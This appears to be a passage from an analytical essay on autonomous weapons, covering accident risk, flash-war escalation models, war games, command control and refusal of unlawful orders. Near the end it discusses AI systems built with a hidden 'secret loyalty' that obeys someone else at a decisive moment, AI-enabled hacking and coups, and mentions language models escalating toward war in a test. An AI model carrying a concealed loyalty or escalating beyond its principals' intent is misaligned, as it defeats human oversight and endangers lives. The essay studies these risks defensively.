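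Neither of the 2026 accounts mentions a weapon that chose its own target, so they are better evidence of frightened people misidentifying aircraft than of autonomous weapons doing so. They also qualify the argument that human errors stay small, since one person in Kuwait apparently made the same mistake three times in a row. But that person could repeat it only until the jet ran out of missiles, and the other Kuwaiti pilots did not automatically make the same mistake.

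The lack of similar cases involving autonomous drones is only weak evidence that they are reliable. A military investigates when it loses a jet, but it may never find out that a drone it launched without a radio link hit the wrong lorry behind enemy lines. The people the drone hits cannot tell whether the software made a mistake.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his book *Normal Accidents* that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. These systems are complex, so their parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and "tightly coupled", so one failure leads to the next before people have time to understand what is happening.

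His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which Scharre retells. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have warned the operators. Another valve then opened to release pressure and stuck open, and its warning light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

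Large autonomous forces would run on complex software that the enemy would be trying to confuse. They would also be tightly coupled, because one command could affect hundreds of weapons within seconds. Scharre sees human approval as a way to loosen the coupling, since it forces a pause between attacks.

Perrow's critics point to "high-reliability organisations", which run dangerous systems for decades with very few accidents. Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. After losing the Thresher in 1963, it introduced SUBSAFE, a programme of strict checks on design, materials, construction and testing. In the next 40 years it lost only one submarine, the Scorpion, which was not SUBSAFE-certified.

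Almost anything that can fail will do so over a long enough time, so the inevitability of accidents is little help in judging how worried to be. The failure rate matters much more. If the chance of failure per activation fell from one in a thousand to one in a million, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 activations would fall from 63 per cent to 0.1 per cent. SUBSAFE suggests that a determined organisation can achieve a very large reduction.

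Aegis is a more relevant example because it can fire automatically and has been at sea since the 1980s. People decided to fire in both of the best-known cases of an Aegis ship shooting down the wrong aircraft, which involved the Vincennes and, 36 years later, the Gettysburg. By the night of the Gettysburg's mistake, Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times, so Aegis crews had had many chances to make one.

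This record depended on more than good software. The investigation into the Gettysburg suggests what else was needed by listing what was missing: crews who had trained together, equipment whose faults had been reported and repaired, and sailors willing to challenge a mistaken captain. The ship had been away from its carrier group for most of six weeks. Even one of the world's richest and most experienced navies can lose this kind of reliability quickly.

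This level of safety would be much harder to achieve with cheap drones. Sailors on an Aegis ship can physically shut the weapon down, but a drone's operators can't do that once it has flown away. The Navy can inspect a few dozen submarines very thoroughly, but nobody could inspect millions of drones that way. An army could concentrate on the software, since all the drones share it, but even that is difficult. Rigorous testing can reduce errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per thousand lines of code, according to figures cited by Scharre, so a program of a million lines would still contain at least 100 errors. Software that learns to recognise targets from pictures adds errors that no engineer can find by reading the code.

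Scharre concluded that applying SUBSAFE's standards to all autonomous weapons in many countries would be "effectively impossible". I think he is right about many countries, though a careful military could probably apply them to a few types of weapon. In a war, that military would be under pressure to send new software to the front before finishing the tests.

### Telling an accident from an attack

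Most of these military failures hit the side that owned the weapon, or its allies. To start a war, a malfunction would have to send weapons against a rival. This is most likely in a crisis, when armed drones might be patrolling close to the other side's forces. Scharre points out that an autonomous drone on patrol might attack a real enemy radar on a day when its commanders wanted no fighting. The drone would have identified the target correctly, but it would have had no information about whether to attack that day.

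The rival government would then have to work out whether someone had ordered the attack. A few stray drones hitting unrelated places would look like a mistake, but a common-mode failure could send dozens of drones at the same kind of target at the same time, just as an order would. A denial would not help much, because a government that had ordered the attack might deny it too.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on what the rival expected beforehand. Let a be the chance that the other side would order such an attack on a given day, and m the chance that a malfunction would cause one. If the two would look identical, the probability that an attack was deliberate is

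a / (a + m)

Suppose *m* is 0.1 per cent. In a quiet year, *a* might be 0.01 per cent, so the probability that the attack was deliberate is about 9 per cent and the rival should suspect an accident. In a crisis, *a* might be 1 per cent, which raises the probability to 91 per cent even though the drones have done the same thing. A crisis would also put more armed drones in the air, which makes accidents more likely. If *m* also rose to 1 per cent, the probability would be 50 per cent. But the rival would have little idea how reliable the other side's software was, and might not allow for the higher risk of an accident.

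The loss of the F-16 in December 2026 was a small version of this problem. The United States at first suspected Iran, but its own forces had caused the loss. An American official told the Washington Post that an Iranian missile was the likely cause, according to Infokava's *US F-16 goes down near the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The United States had carried out a wave of strikes on Iran after losing a helicopter in June, and analysts thought it might retaliate again if it confirmed that Iran was responsible.

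Iran's military command said the next day that another American jet had shot down the F-16 by accident, but at least one Iranian media outlet had credited Iran with the shootdown before retracting the claim, according to The American Conservative's *Iran War Day 281*. CENTCOM confirmed on 6 December, two days after the loss, that an American aircraft was responsible.

The United States did wait for an investigation, which is encouraging, but waiting was fairly easy because the pilot was safe and the incident was over. Iran had much more reason for anger in 1988. Its government said the airliner was shot down deliberately, yet it did not widen the war and accepted a ceasefire with Iraq later that month. Iran was exhausted after eight years of fighting, so its restraint may not show how a stronger country would act.

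After a mass drone attack, investigators might find the fault in the wreckage, as Ukrainian experts found the list of targets in the computers of Russian drones. That would take time, and the attacked country's government would have to judge before then whether more drones were coming. The country that launched the drones might not be able to tell it. Knight Capital's engineers had full access to their own software, but its faulty orders continued for 45 minutes.

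## Could opposing autonomous forces escalate faster than people can stop them?

Faulty software caused Knight Capital's losses, but two automated forces could get out of control even with software that worked as intended if each response set off a stronger one from the other side. In CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), Scharre compared this danger to sudden stock-market crashes. He also noted that Chinese military academics have speculated about a "battlefield singularity", when combat becomes too fast for human decisions.

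*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a flash war as starting with an error, but the crash it uses as a comparison began with an ordinary sale.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the agencies that regulate American futures and stock markets. Investors were already nervous that afternoon because of the Greek debt crisis. At 2:32 pm a mutual-fund company, Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The value of an E-Mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

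It left the sale to a program that aimed to trade at 9 per cent of the market's volume in the previous minute. The program did this "without regard to price or time", according to the official report that Mother Jones (2010) quotes.

For about nine minutes, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the extra contracts. Over the next three minutes, they sold aggressively. Their sales increased trading volume, which made Waddell & Reed's program sell faster, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. For another minute and a half, the traders mostly traded contracts back and forth among themselves because too few other investors wanted to buy.

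The program's rule made sense on an ordinary day, when heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers. But on 6 May, much of the trading came from computers reselling the same contracts to each other. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, longer-term investors sold about 80,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, including 35,000 from the program, while other longer-term investors bought only about 50,000.

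At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where E-Minis trade, stopped trading in them for five seconds. The pause interrupted the feedback between the computers. Some buyers returned, and prices steadied and then rose, even though the program that had started the feedback kept selling until 2:51.

Individual shares were also disrupted. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices over 60 per cent away from those of moments before, some at a penny or less and others at up to $100,000, according to the official findings quoted by TraderPlanet. The Los Angeles Times (2010) reported that the Dow Jones index fell more than 600 points within 15 minutes but finished the day only 347 points down.

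In June 2010 the SEC approved a longer halt for individual shares. If a share's price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, every American exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). An advisory committee later found that the five-second pause in Chicago had worked well, but warned that it might be too short if big news broke (FOW, *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*).

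### Why a battlefield has no trading halt

The exchange could stop the crash because every E-Mini order passed through its computers. It could halt all the traders at once, so nobody fell behind a rival by waiting. Scharre points out that battlefields have no such safeguard. No organisation can see both sides' forces in full, and no government at war would let an outsider switch off its weapons.

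A pause brought back buyers in Chicago, and each side could build one into its own weapons, but the other side might destroy them while they waited. In *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), published by the American research institute RAND, defence researcher Burgess Laird describes a related problem. Weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might attack harder when the enemy slows down, even if the enemy meant to signal restraint.

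Exchanges can also undo some of the damage from a market crash, as they did in 2010 by cancelling trades made at absurd prices, but nobody can undo the deaths from a missile strike.

### How fast could the responses grow?

Suppose two forces take turns responding to each other. Each response is g times as strong as the last, and τ is the number of seconds between one response and the next. After T seconds there have been T/τ responses, so the strength of the latest one, compared with the first attack, is

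g^(T/τ)

Suppose each response is 1.2 times as strong as the attack before it (g = 1.2) and comes 10 seconds later (τ = 10 seconds). If nobody intervenes for 300 seconds, there will be 30 responses, and the last will be about 237 times as strong as the first attack. If the first attack used one drone, the two sides would have launched about 1,400 between them. The high-frequency traders' heavy selling began slightly less than five minutes before the halt in Chicago.

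If g is 0.9, the last response is about 4 per cent as strong as the first attack. The attacks add up to less than ten times the strength of the first, however long the exchange continues. In that case, faster machines would end the fight sooner.

The table gives the strength of the latest response after five minutes as a multiple of the first attack.

| g | One response every 10 seconds | One response every minute | One response every 30 minutes |
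|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.6 | No response yet |
| 1.05 | 4.3 | 1.3 | No response yet |
| 1.2 | 237 | 2.5 | No response yet |
| 1.5 | About 190,000 | 7.6 | No response yet |

The figure of 190,000 is unrealistic because both sides would run out of weapons long before reaching it. The model is useful only for the early part of a fight, while both sides still have plenty of weapons left.

The two sides may also respond differently. If one always responds with 1.2 times the force it received and the other with 0.8 times, the fight shrinks by 4 per cent with each pair of responses, because 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. One side's restraint can therefore stop the fight from growing, though that side may lose more drones.

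Nobody has measured g or τ for opposing autonomous forces, and most disagreement about flash wars is about how large g and τ would be. In Lin-Greenberg's war games, players responded mildly to losing a drone, which suggests that g could be below 1 when people decide and only machines are lost. But the players were responding to a single loss and had time to talk.

The two sides may also disagree about what counts as an attack. *Summary Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, from the American research organisation CNA, warns that the thresholds for unmanned systems are still ambiguous. In 2016, for example, China seized an American underwater drone, which it called a hazard to navigation, and the United States called the seizure unlawful. One side's software could classify such an incident as routine and the other's as an attack.

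Leaders might even choose rules that push g above 1. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which governments program "red lines" into their drone fleets and tighten them to look tough in negotiations. When a drone crosses one side's line, the automatic counter-attack crosses a more serious line on the other side, which triggers another counter-attack, and the cycle continues. Leaders find it hard to reverse this because doing so would make them look weak at home.

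The scenario ends with the death of almost everyone, but it requires governments to have given up nearly all control over tens of millions of drones. The political pressure to look tough is much more plausible and could make a smaller clash worse.

### Predictable to the owner, unpredictable to the enemy

Armies could try to avoid harmful feedback by testing their weapons thoroughly. Aguirre points out in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* that this is difficult because a weapon must be predictable to its owner but not to the enemy, who could otherwise defeat it. If a drone always turned towards a certain radar signal, for instance, the enemy could use that signal to lure it into a trap.

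Each army therefore has good reason to keep its software secret and vary its drones' behaviour. An army can test its drones against its best guess at the enemy's drones, but usually not against the enemy's current software. The two forces might meet for the first time in a crisis, and neither government would know how they would affect each other. Trading firms had a milder version of this problem in 2010, because a firm could know its own program's rules without knowing how the programs would behave together.

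An army can partly avoid the dilemma by making some of a weapon's behaviour predictable and leaving the rest uncertain. A drone might choose its route at random but never cross a particular line or fire first. Its owner could test those limits without revealing the route. But if the enemy discovered the limits, it could place its own weapons just beyond the line and safely prepare an attack.

### What happened in war games

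In 2020 RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, which includes a war game about a future conflict in East Asia. The game set China against the United States, Japan and South Korea, and all four had large numbers of autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, describes the moves.

China began by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from the AI system that advised its commanders, but the attack had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. The United States and Japan then held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy, but China only watched.

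China's AI next directed a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down some of their unmanned aircraft.

The United States and Japan then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China responded with a full-scale missile attack on the American and Japanese fleets, which withdrew after suffering some damage and casualties. China declared victory and the game ended, but the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

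RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The moves the foundation describes are better evidence of misunderstanding than of speed. The Americans did not understand a blockade that software had recommended, and China may have thought that destroying uncrewed ships and aircraft carried little risk. People decided to sink the submarine after judging China's behaviour unacceptable. The missile defences set to full autonomy did not provoke any attack.

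RAND also expected less escalation when people made the decisions and machines faced the danger, which was roughly how the United States and Japan operated. It expected the most when those roles were reversed, as happened more often on the Chinese side. Deaths make a strong response more likely, which raises g, while automated decisions reduce τ. But the more cautious American and Japanese approach also let China choose when to escalate.

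A single game cannot show how often any of this would happen, and different players might have made different choices. RAND called its study exploratory and recommended more games.

The Center for a New American Security and Stanford's Hoover Institution later ran a war game about a crisis in the South China Sea, in which China and the United States both used large forces of unmanned ships, submarines and aircraft. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reported in 2024 that the experts who took part wanted the United States and its allies to adopt safety rules for these systems even if China refused. This fits the model, in which restraint on one side can keep a fight from growing. But the organisers designed the game to explore such rules, so it is weak evidence about how likely a flash war is without them.

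CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two games from 2023 that were closer to an experiment. All 29 players had at least ten years' experience in national security. They advised Green State, a fictional country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups and told only one group how advanced Purple State's AI was.

This made no statistically significant difference to how the groups first responded. More than 60 per cent of the players in each group combined different kinds of measures, such as diplomacy and economic pressure. The players also looked for ways to calm the crisis, although some worried that Purple State's automated warning systems might misclassify extra surveillance flights as preparation for an attack.

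CSIS criticizes researchers for not testing their claims about flash wars and other risks from military AI. The criticism is fair, but CSIS's own games didn't test flash wars either. Purple State escalated according to a script, whatever the players did, so no feedback could develop. The players chose their responses from a list, and no automated forces reacted to each other. With only 29 players, the games could also have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

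### Do weapons travel too slowly for a flash war?

A trade takes effect almost as soon as a computer accepts it, but drones and missiles have to reach their targets. If each side waits for a weapon to hit before responding, τ is roughly the decision time plus the weapon's travel time. Automating the decision shortens the decision time but not the travel time.

The table compares a human decision that takes five minutes with an automated one that takes one second. The speeds and distances are round numbers chosen for illustration.

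| Type of attack | Time to arrive | τ with a human decision | τ with an automated decision | Increase in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on a network already open to the attacker | 1 second | 5 minutes | 2 seconds | 150 times |
| Drone 500 metres away, flying at 180 km/h | 10 seconds | 5 minutes 10 seconds | 11 seconds | 28 times |
| Missile 20 km away, flying at the speed of sound | 1 minute | 6 minutes | 1 minute | 6 times |
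| Cruise missile 500 km away, flying at 900 km/h | 33 minutes | 38 minutes | 33 minutes | 1.15 times |
| Drone 500 km away, flying at 180 km/h | 2 hours 47 minutes | 2 hours 52 minutes | 2 hours 47 minutes | 1.03 times |

Automation therefore makes a very large difference at close range but almost none for attacks from 500 kilometres away. This is a strong objection to the idea that automated forces could fight a whole war between distant countries in a few minutes.

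Long flight times do less to slow escalation if software responds to launches instead of hits. Each side could then order larger and larger launches within seconds, while the first drones were still hours from their targets. People might use those hours to call the drones back, but not if the drones had no radio link, like those Russia sent to Zaporizhzhia.

Autonomous systems could also give leaders more time. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) suggests that automation could make military communications more secure and harder to disrupt. A government that can still contact its forces after an attack has less reason to rush its response.

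### Would leaders give up control?

Leaders will probably keep control of the decision to start a major war. CSIS thinks no senior leader is likely to hand every decision to an algorithm in a crisis, and Horowitz expects leaders to resist losing control over escalation. But leaders may accept automation in many smaller decisions without expecting them to combine into something larger.

Armed forces already let some weapons fire automatically when people would be too slow. Warships have automatic defences, and CNAS's *Are AI-Powered Killer Robots Inevitable?* (2020) describes armoured vehicles that intercept a rocket-propelled grenade before the crew knows about it. In RAND's war game, players changed how autonomous their systems were to show resolve. A leader might similarly set weapons to fire automatically as a threat, while hoping they never fire.

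Programmers can write rules that make escalation less likely. For example, a patrol might fire at most one shot for each shot it receives and withdraw after the third, which would keep g at or below 1 on that side. An enemy that discovered the rule could exploit it, but people would still decide how to respond after the patrol withdrew.

The goals people give software may matter as much as its speed. In a small test described in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), language models playing two nuclear rivals avoided war until the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

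### Where a flash war is most plausible

People have the least time to make decisions when opposing drones or ships patrol close to each other. Altmann and Sauer's example of two swarms close together in a crisis is therefore more convincing than the scenario of a flash war between distant missile forces. The danger would be greatest in disputed waters or along a tense border, where both sides might keep armed patrols within range of each other for weeks.

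Air defences already work at machine speed, but most of their shots don't provoke an automatic response. If a ship destroys an incoming missile, the enemy loses only a missile it meant to use up. The danger is greater if the ship shoots down a patrol drone by mistake, or if its software is allowed to attack the launcher as well as the missile. The enemy might then lose people or valuable equipment and respond with more force.

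Distance matters very little in cyber operations. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation argues that defenders will have to let software respond on its own, because waiting for human approval would cause critical delays. Blocking an intruder is unlikely to escalate a conflict, but automatically attacking the intruder's network might. Such an exchange could not continue indefinitely, because attackers often need to find a way into a network in advance and may lose that access once they use it.

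The fastest physical fights would also tend to be small because they involve only the weapons nearby. Suppose two patrols have 96 drones each, and one drone makes the first attack. With g at 1.2 and a response every 10 seconds, the patrols would run out of drones in a little over three minutes. Governments would then have to decide what to do about the wreckage and any deaths, but the machines in that area could not continue the fight.

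A clash between autonomous forces could become a large war within minutes only if software controlling a wider force treated the clash as the start of a war and launched weapons from elsewhere. Most of those weapons would need half an hour or more to travel 500 kilometres. Giving a person five minutes to decide whether to launch them would delay the attack very little, and that person could find out whether the first shot was a mistake.

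## Who could start, stop or seize an autonomous force?

A five-minute human check helps only if the person making it can hold the weapons back and nobody else can release them. Since the 1950s, nuclear planners have struggled to ensure that weapons always work when the right person gives the order and never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never problem. Narang (2020) describes it as a balance between positive control, which keeps weapons usable on authorized orders, and negative control, which prevents any other use.

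Feaver and Geers use American history in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* to explain why the two aims conflict. In 1957 President Eisenhower authorised commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances if there was no time to get a decision from him or a successor. Giving subordinates or machines advance authority to use force is called pre-delegation. Eisenhower's decision made it harder for an enemy to disarm the United States by killing its leaders. But a commander who might have to act alone needed everything required for a valid order. That meant no coded lock could stop the commander from using the weapons, and people further down the chain could not have told a legitimate order from an unauthorised one.

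Commanders may also interpret their authority broadly. General Curtis LeMay, who ran the American bomber force, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet planes massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. Arceneaux (2023) argues in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that letting lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes unintended use more likely, even if neither side crosses the other's red lines.

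Armies face the same trade-off with autonomous weapons. Drones kept armed in their launchers can attack sooner, but fewer people have to act before they do. If a local commander can release them, they remain usable after an enemy destroys headquarters, but that commander can also start a war. Feaver and Geers expected civilians to find it hard to take back authority from a commander in a fast-moving crisis, even after communications recovered. A drone without a radio link keeps working under jamming, but nobody can call it back.

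### From the order to the weapon

A leader who orders an attack with 96 drones needs 288 to 576 people, plus headquarters staff, if each drone takes the three to six people that Bondar and Mande count. With a system like China's Atlas, the same attack reportedly takes one operator and the crews of two launch vehicles.

| Stage | 96 piloted drones | 96 autonomous drones |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Leader, minister and senior commanders | The same people, or fewer if the leader can reach the operator directly |
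| Planning | Staff officers and lawyers choose and check targets | Staff may set only an area and a type of target |
| Preparation | Crews arm the drones | Crews load the launchers, perhaps weeks earlier |
| Launch | 96 pilots | One operator |
| Attack | Each pilot sees a target and can hold back | Nobody has to watch |

Many people still have to build, move and load autonomous drones, but they may finish before anyone gives the order to attack. A soldier who loads a launcher in peacetime is doing a routine job and has no unlawful order to refuse. If an unlawful order comes later, then to stop the attack the soldier might have to break into a vehicle that now belongs to another unit.

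People in the chain of command also pass information upwards. A lawyer can ask why a school is on the target list, for example. An autonomous force has fewer people who could notice such mistakes. In its revised targeting doctrine, quoted by NDTV, the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", so in future the targeting process may not even begin with a human decision.

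If an order has to pass through k people in turn, and each would block it with probability r, the chance that it gets through is

(1 − r)ᵏ

If each person has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, an order that needs ten people has about a 60 per cent chance of being carried out, and one that needs two has about a 90 per cent chance. This assumes that people decide independently and that the leader cannot replace anyone who refuses, neither of which is always true.

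### How much has refusal been worth?

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament, which had the power to demand that he lift it. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes how officers at several levels obstructed the operation. Colonel Kim Moon-sang delayed the army's helicopters by 40 minutes by refusing three times to let them enter Seoul's airspace, because nobody would clearly explain the purpose of the flight. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun was ordered to bring lawmakers out of the building, but told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge.

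The head of the special forces, Kwak Jong-keun, sent soldiers to parliament but refused to have them drag lawmakers out, according to Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024). The Korea Times (2024) reported that soldiers sent to seize the election commission's servers stalled by eating instant noodles at a nearby shop. Lawmakers voted to end martial law at 01:02, just over two and a half hours after Yoon declared it. The Constitutional Court later found that the vote was possible only because the public resisted and the soldiers and police acted passively (translated in Korea Pro's *Full text*, 2025).

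Many soldiers and police also obeyed orders that night. Soldiers broke windows to get into parliament, and police blocked its entrances. One army corps stayed in its barracks after its legal adviser objected, but other corps sent troops. At the election commission, soldiers took the phones of staff on duty and recorded the computer systems. The police chief did not carry out an order to arrest lawmakers, but he sent hundreds of officers to parliament, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office for doing so, according to Associated Press' *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement* (2025). Several of the officers who resisted had already carried out part of their orders. Their resistance mattered because it caused delay, and 40 minutes was about a quarter of the time between the declaration and the vote.

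In Beijing in 1989 there was more time, but a refusal achieved much less. On 18 May Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into the city to enforce martial law against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. According to the indictment in Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025), he told his superiors to find someone else. But he still passed the order to his army's political commissar. His superiors dismissed him within a week, and a court later sentenced him to five years in prison. The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* recounts that the army killed hundreds of unarmed people in early June, or thousands by some estimates.

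A refusal matters most when the leader cannot find a replacement in time. China's leaders had two weeks and many other generals to turn to, whereas Yoon had one night. The total number of people in the chain of command therefore matters less than how many of them the leader cannot quickly bypass, such as the colonel who controlled Seoul's airspace.

Soldiers usually obey, and refusals may seem more common than they are because people remember them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Most presumably needed soldiers to go along with an illegal seizure of power. Forethought adds that soldiers in established democracies stay loyal partly because they expect other soldiers to do the same. Soldiers can therefore refuse in groups or not at all.

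Whether soldiers expect to be punished also matters. Semafor's *South Korea's military resisted martial law attempt* (2024) quotes a lawmaker who thought the troops were moving slowly on purpose, perhaps because they knew courts had punished people who took part in earlier coups. Law alone was not enough in 1952, when a South Korean president ignored parliament's vote to end martial law (ICONnect, *Testing Democratic Resilience*). South Korea is now considering rules that would let soldiers refuse some unlawful orders (Hwang 2026, *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?*).

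Refusal is therefore an unreliable check, but it has worked against a sudden and plainly illegal order. It would be much less useful against a mass launch, even if the same number of people objected, because all the drones could be in the air within minutes, leaving almost no time to stall.

### What does a weapon do when it loses its link?

Someone who learns of a mistake after launch can still limit the damage if the weapons can receive a recall order. If the link fails, the drone follows its programmed procedure. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* points out that these procedures differ between manufacturers, which makes drones harder for air traffic controllers to predict. The procedures can also fail. Many drones fly home automatically when they lose contact, but Mark's *What Happens When a Drone Loses Its Way?* describes a US Army Shadow that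 did not.

| After losing its link, the drone | Can the owner cancel the attack? | What the enemy gains by jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to base | The attack ends anyway | Stops the attack |
| Circles and waits | Yes, if the link returns in time | Delays the attack, and may stop it |
| Disables itself | The attack ends anyway | Stops the attack and destroys the drone |
| Continues to a target that a person chose | No | Little |
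| Continues and chooses new targets | No | Little |

The last column shows why jamming pushes designers towards drones that continue after losing their link. Russia's V2U and the quadcopters in Ukraine's 2024 test went further and flew without any link.

The Pentagon has tried to distinguish between the last two rows. Its 2012 directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles from choosing new targets if they lost communications. That rule did not cover weapons that the Pentagon had approved as fully autonomous.

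Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, proposes that drones lose permissions quickly and regain them slowly. A drone that loses its link and satellite navigation might keep flying and tracking targets, but it would lose permission to attack any target it could not identify well enough with its own sensors. It would regain that permission only after good signals had lasted a while or an operator had confirmed it. If permission returned too easily, an enemy could use short bursts of jamming to influence when the drone is allowed to fire.

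Oktenli anticipates the objection that an enemy would jam continuously to create a safe area. He replies that leaving a drone with full authority does not defeat the jamming and "simply converts uncertainty into permission". This is a good argument for an army that can forgo some attacks. An army whose front line is collapsing may accept the uncertainty, because a drone that only tracks a tank does not stop the tank.

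Soldiers have never been able to recall a bullet or a shell, and CNAS (2021) notes that the US military long ago fielded munitions that complete an attack by themselves after a person fires them. A shell usually lands within a minute or two, so few people will change their minds while it is in the air. A Harpy differs mainly because it can search for hours, and a government may learn a great deal in that time.

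The number of weapons still in the air when a government orders a halt is roughly the number launched per hour multiplied by the hours each one flies. Russia launched 1,567 drones over two days in May 2026, or about 33 an hour. If they flew for three hours on average, about 100 were in the air at any moment. If Russia and Ukraine had agreed an immediate ceasefire during the attack, those drones would have kept hitting targets for hours unless Russia could recall them or Ukraine could stop them.

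Governments can plan around this by halting launches several hours before a ceasefire begins. That does not help if a leader has just learned that a false alarm prompted the attack, and it works badly for weapons that wait days for a target. The country under attack may also be jamming the recall order. It would have to stop jamming to let the order through, when it has little reason to trust the attacker's promise to send one.

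### Insiders and intruders

Someone who already has access to an autonomous force could misuse it. A rebellious colonel who wants to use a regiment has to persuade or deceive its soldiers. With an autonomous force, the colonel might need only valid codes and a few technicians who believe the order is genuine. Pre-delegation makes this easier because, as Feaver and Geers explain, an order from the local commander alone has to look valid.

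Forethought describes how insiders who build military software could give it a "secret loyalty", so that it appears to serve the army but would obey someone else at a decisive moment. In April 2025, Forethought judged that hiding such a loyalty in a prominent AI system would be very difficult, because many employees would have to take part or fail to notice. It expected this to become much easier once AI systems did most of the work of developing their successors, since a chief executive could then act without human help.

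An outsider might instead hack into the force. Forethought argues that if one company's AI designed most of an army's autonomous systems, many of them could share the same weaknesses, and an intruder who found a few could disable some weapons and control others. This would be another common-mode failure, but an enemy would choose when it happened. An intruder also gains more from an autonomous force than from an ordinary one, because someone who seized 96 piloted drones would still need 96 pilots to use them.

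AI is also getting better at finding such weaknesses. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a 2026 forum post, argues that other developers will soon match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model, and that fewer people will then be needed to carry out a politically damaging attack. Causing disruption is much easier than controlling a military force for days while its owners try to shut it down, so the argument supports a fear of disruptive attacks rather than of someone seizing a whole army. Defenders can use the same models, and Forethought recommends that governments use them to secure critical systems before deploying autonomous forces widely.

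A drone with no radio receiver can't be recalled, but nobody can take it over by radio in mid-flight either. An intruder would have to reach its software before launch, through an update, the factory or the computer that assigns its targets. The Pentagon's software rules, in force since September 2026, cover part of this risk. They treat AI-written code as unverified and require a person to approve AI-written changes to functions critical to safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

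### A leader who turns the force on opponents at home

A head of state who already commands the force could misuse it without breaking into it. Forethought imagines a military that rushes to buy robots during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. The robots would then follow some illegal orders. Forethought says people's reluctance to carry out such orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history, and fears that a leader with enough obedient machines could stage a coup without any human support.

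South Korea's case shows how hard it would be to program a substitute for that reluctance. The seven military lawyers who objected to the seizure of the election commission's servers had to interpret the constitution, the martial law statute and the rules of evidence. Software that could refuse illegal orders would have to make similar judgements, perhaps while the president's own lawyers argued the opposite. Forethought concedes that people may not trust machines to do this. Generals would also worry that such weapons might refuse a lawful order in wartime, which is the "always" half of the dilemma.

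Present-day drones would be poorly suited to a coup like Yoon's, because an exploding drone cannot carry anyone. He allegedly told a commander that four soldiers should carry out each lawmaker, according to The Korea Times' *Yoon gave specific orders for martial law arrests, says army commander* (2024). Removing 100 lawmakers at once would have taken 400 soldiers. Forethought's scenarios depend on machines that can replace soldiers completely, but a leader willing to kill would not need machines that capable. Xu objected in 1989 that the students were mixed in with the public and that troops could not tell them apart. This would not slow down drones programmed to attack everyone in a square.

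### Who sent the drones?

If nobody claims an attack, the targeted country has to work out who was responsible before it can respond, a difficulty Russell and Kallenborn discussed on the Future of Life Institute podcast. Radio signals can help locate a pilot, but a drone without a radio link sends none. Its parts may come from ordinary shops, as the computers in Russia's attack drones did, so they reveal little about who assembled it. Because small drones have a short range, the launch site may even be inside the country under attack.

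Few organisations could build and move 100,000 drones unnoticed, and the wreckage would give investigators plenty to study. An attack by a few dozen drones would be harder to attribute, because a small group could carry it out and copy another country's design. During a crisis the victim would already have an obvious suspect, and a third party that wanted a war could exploit that.

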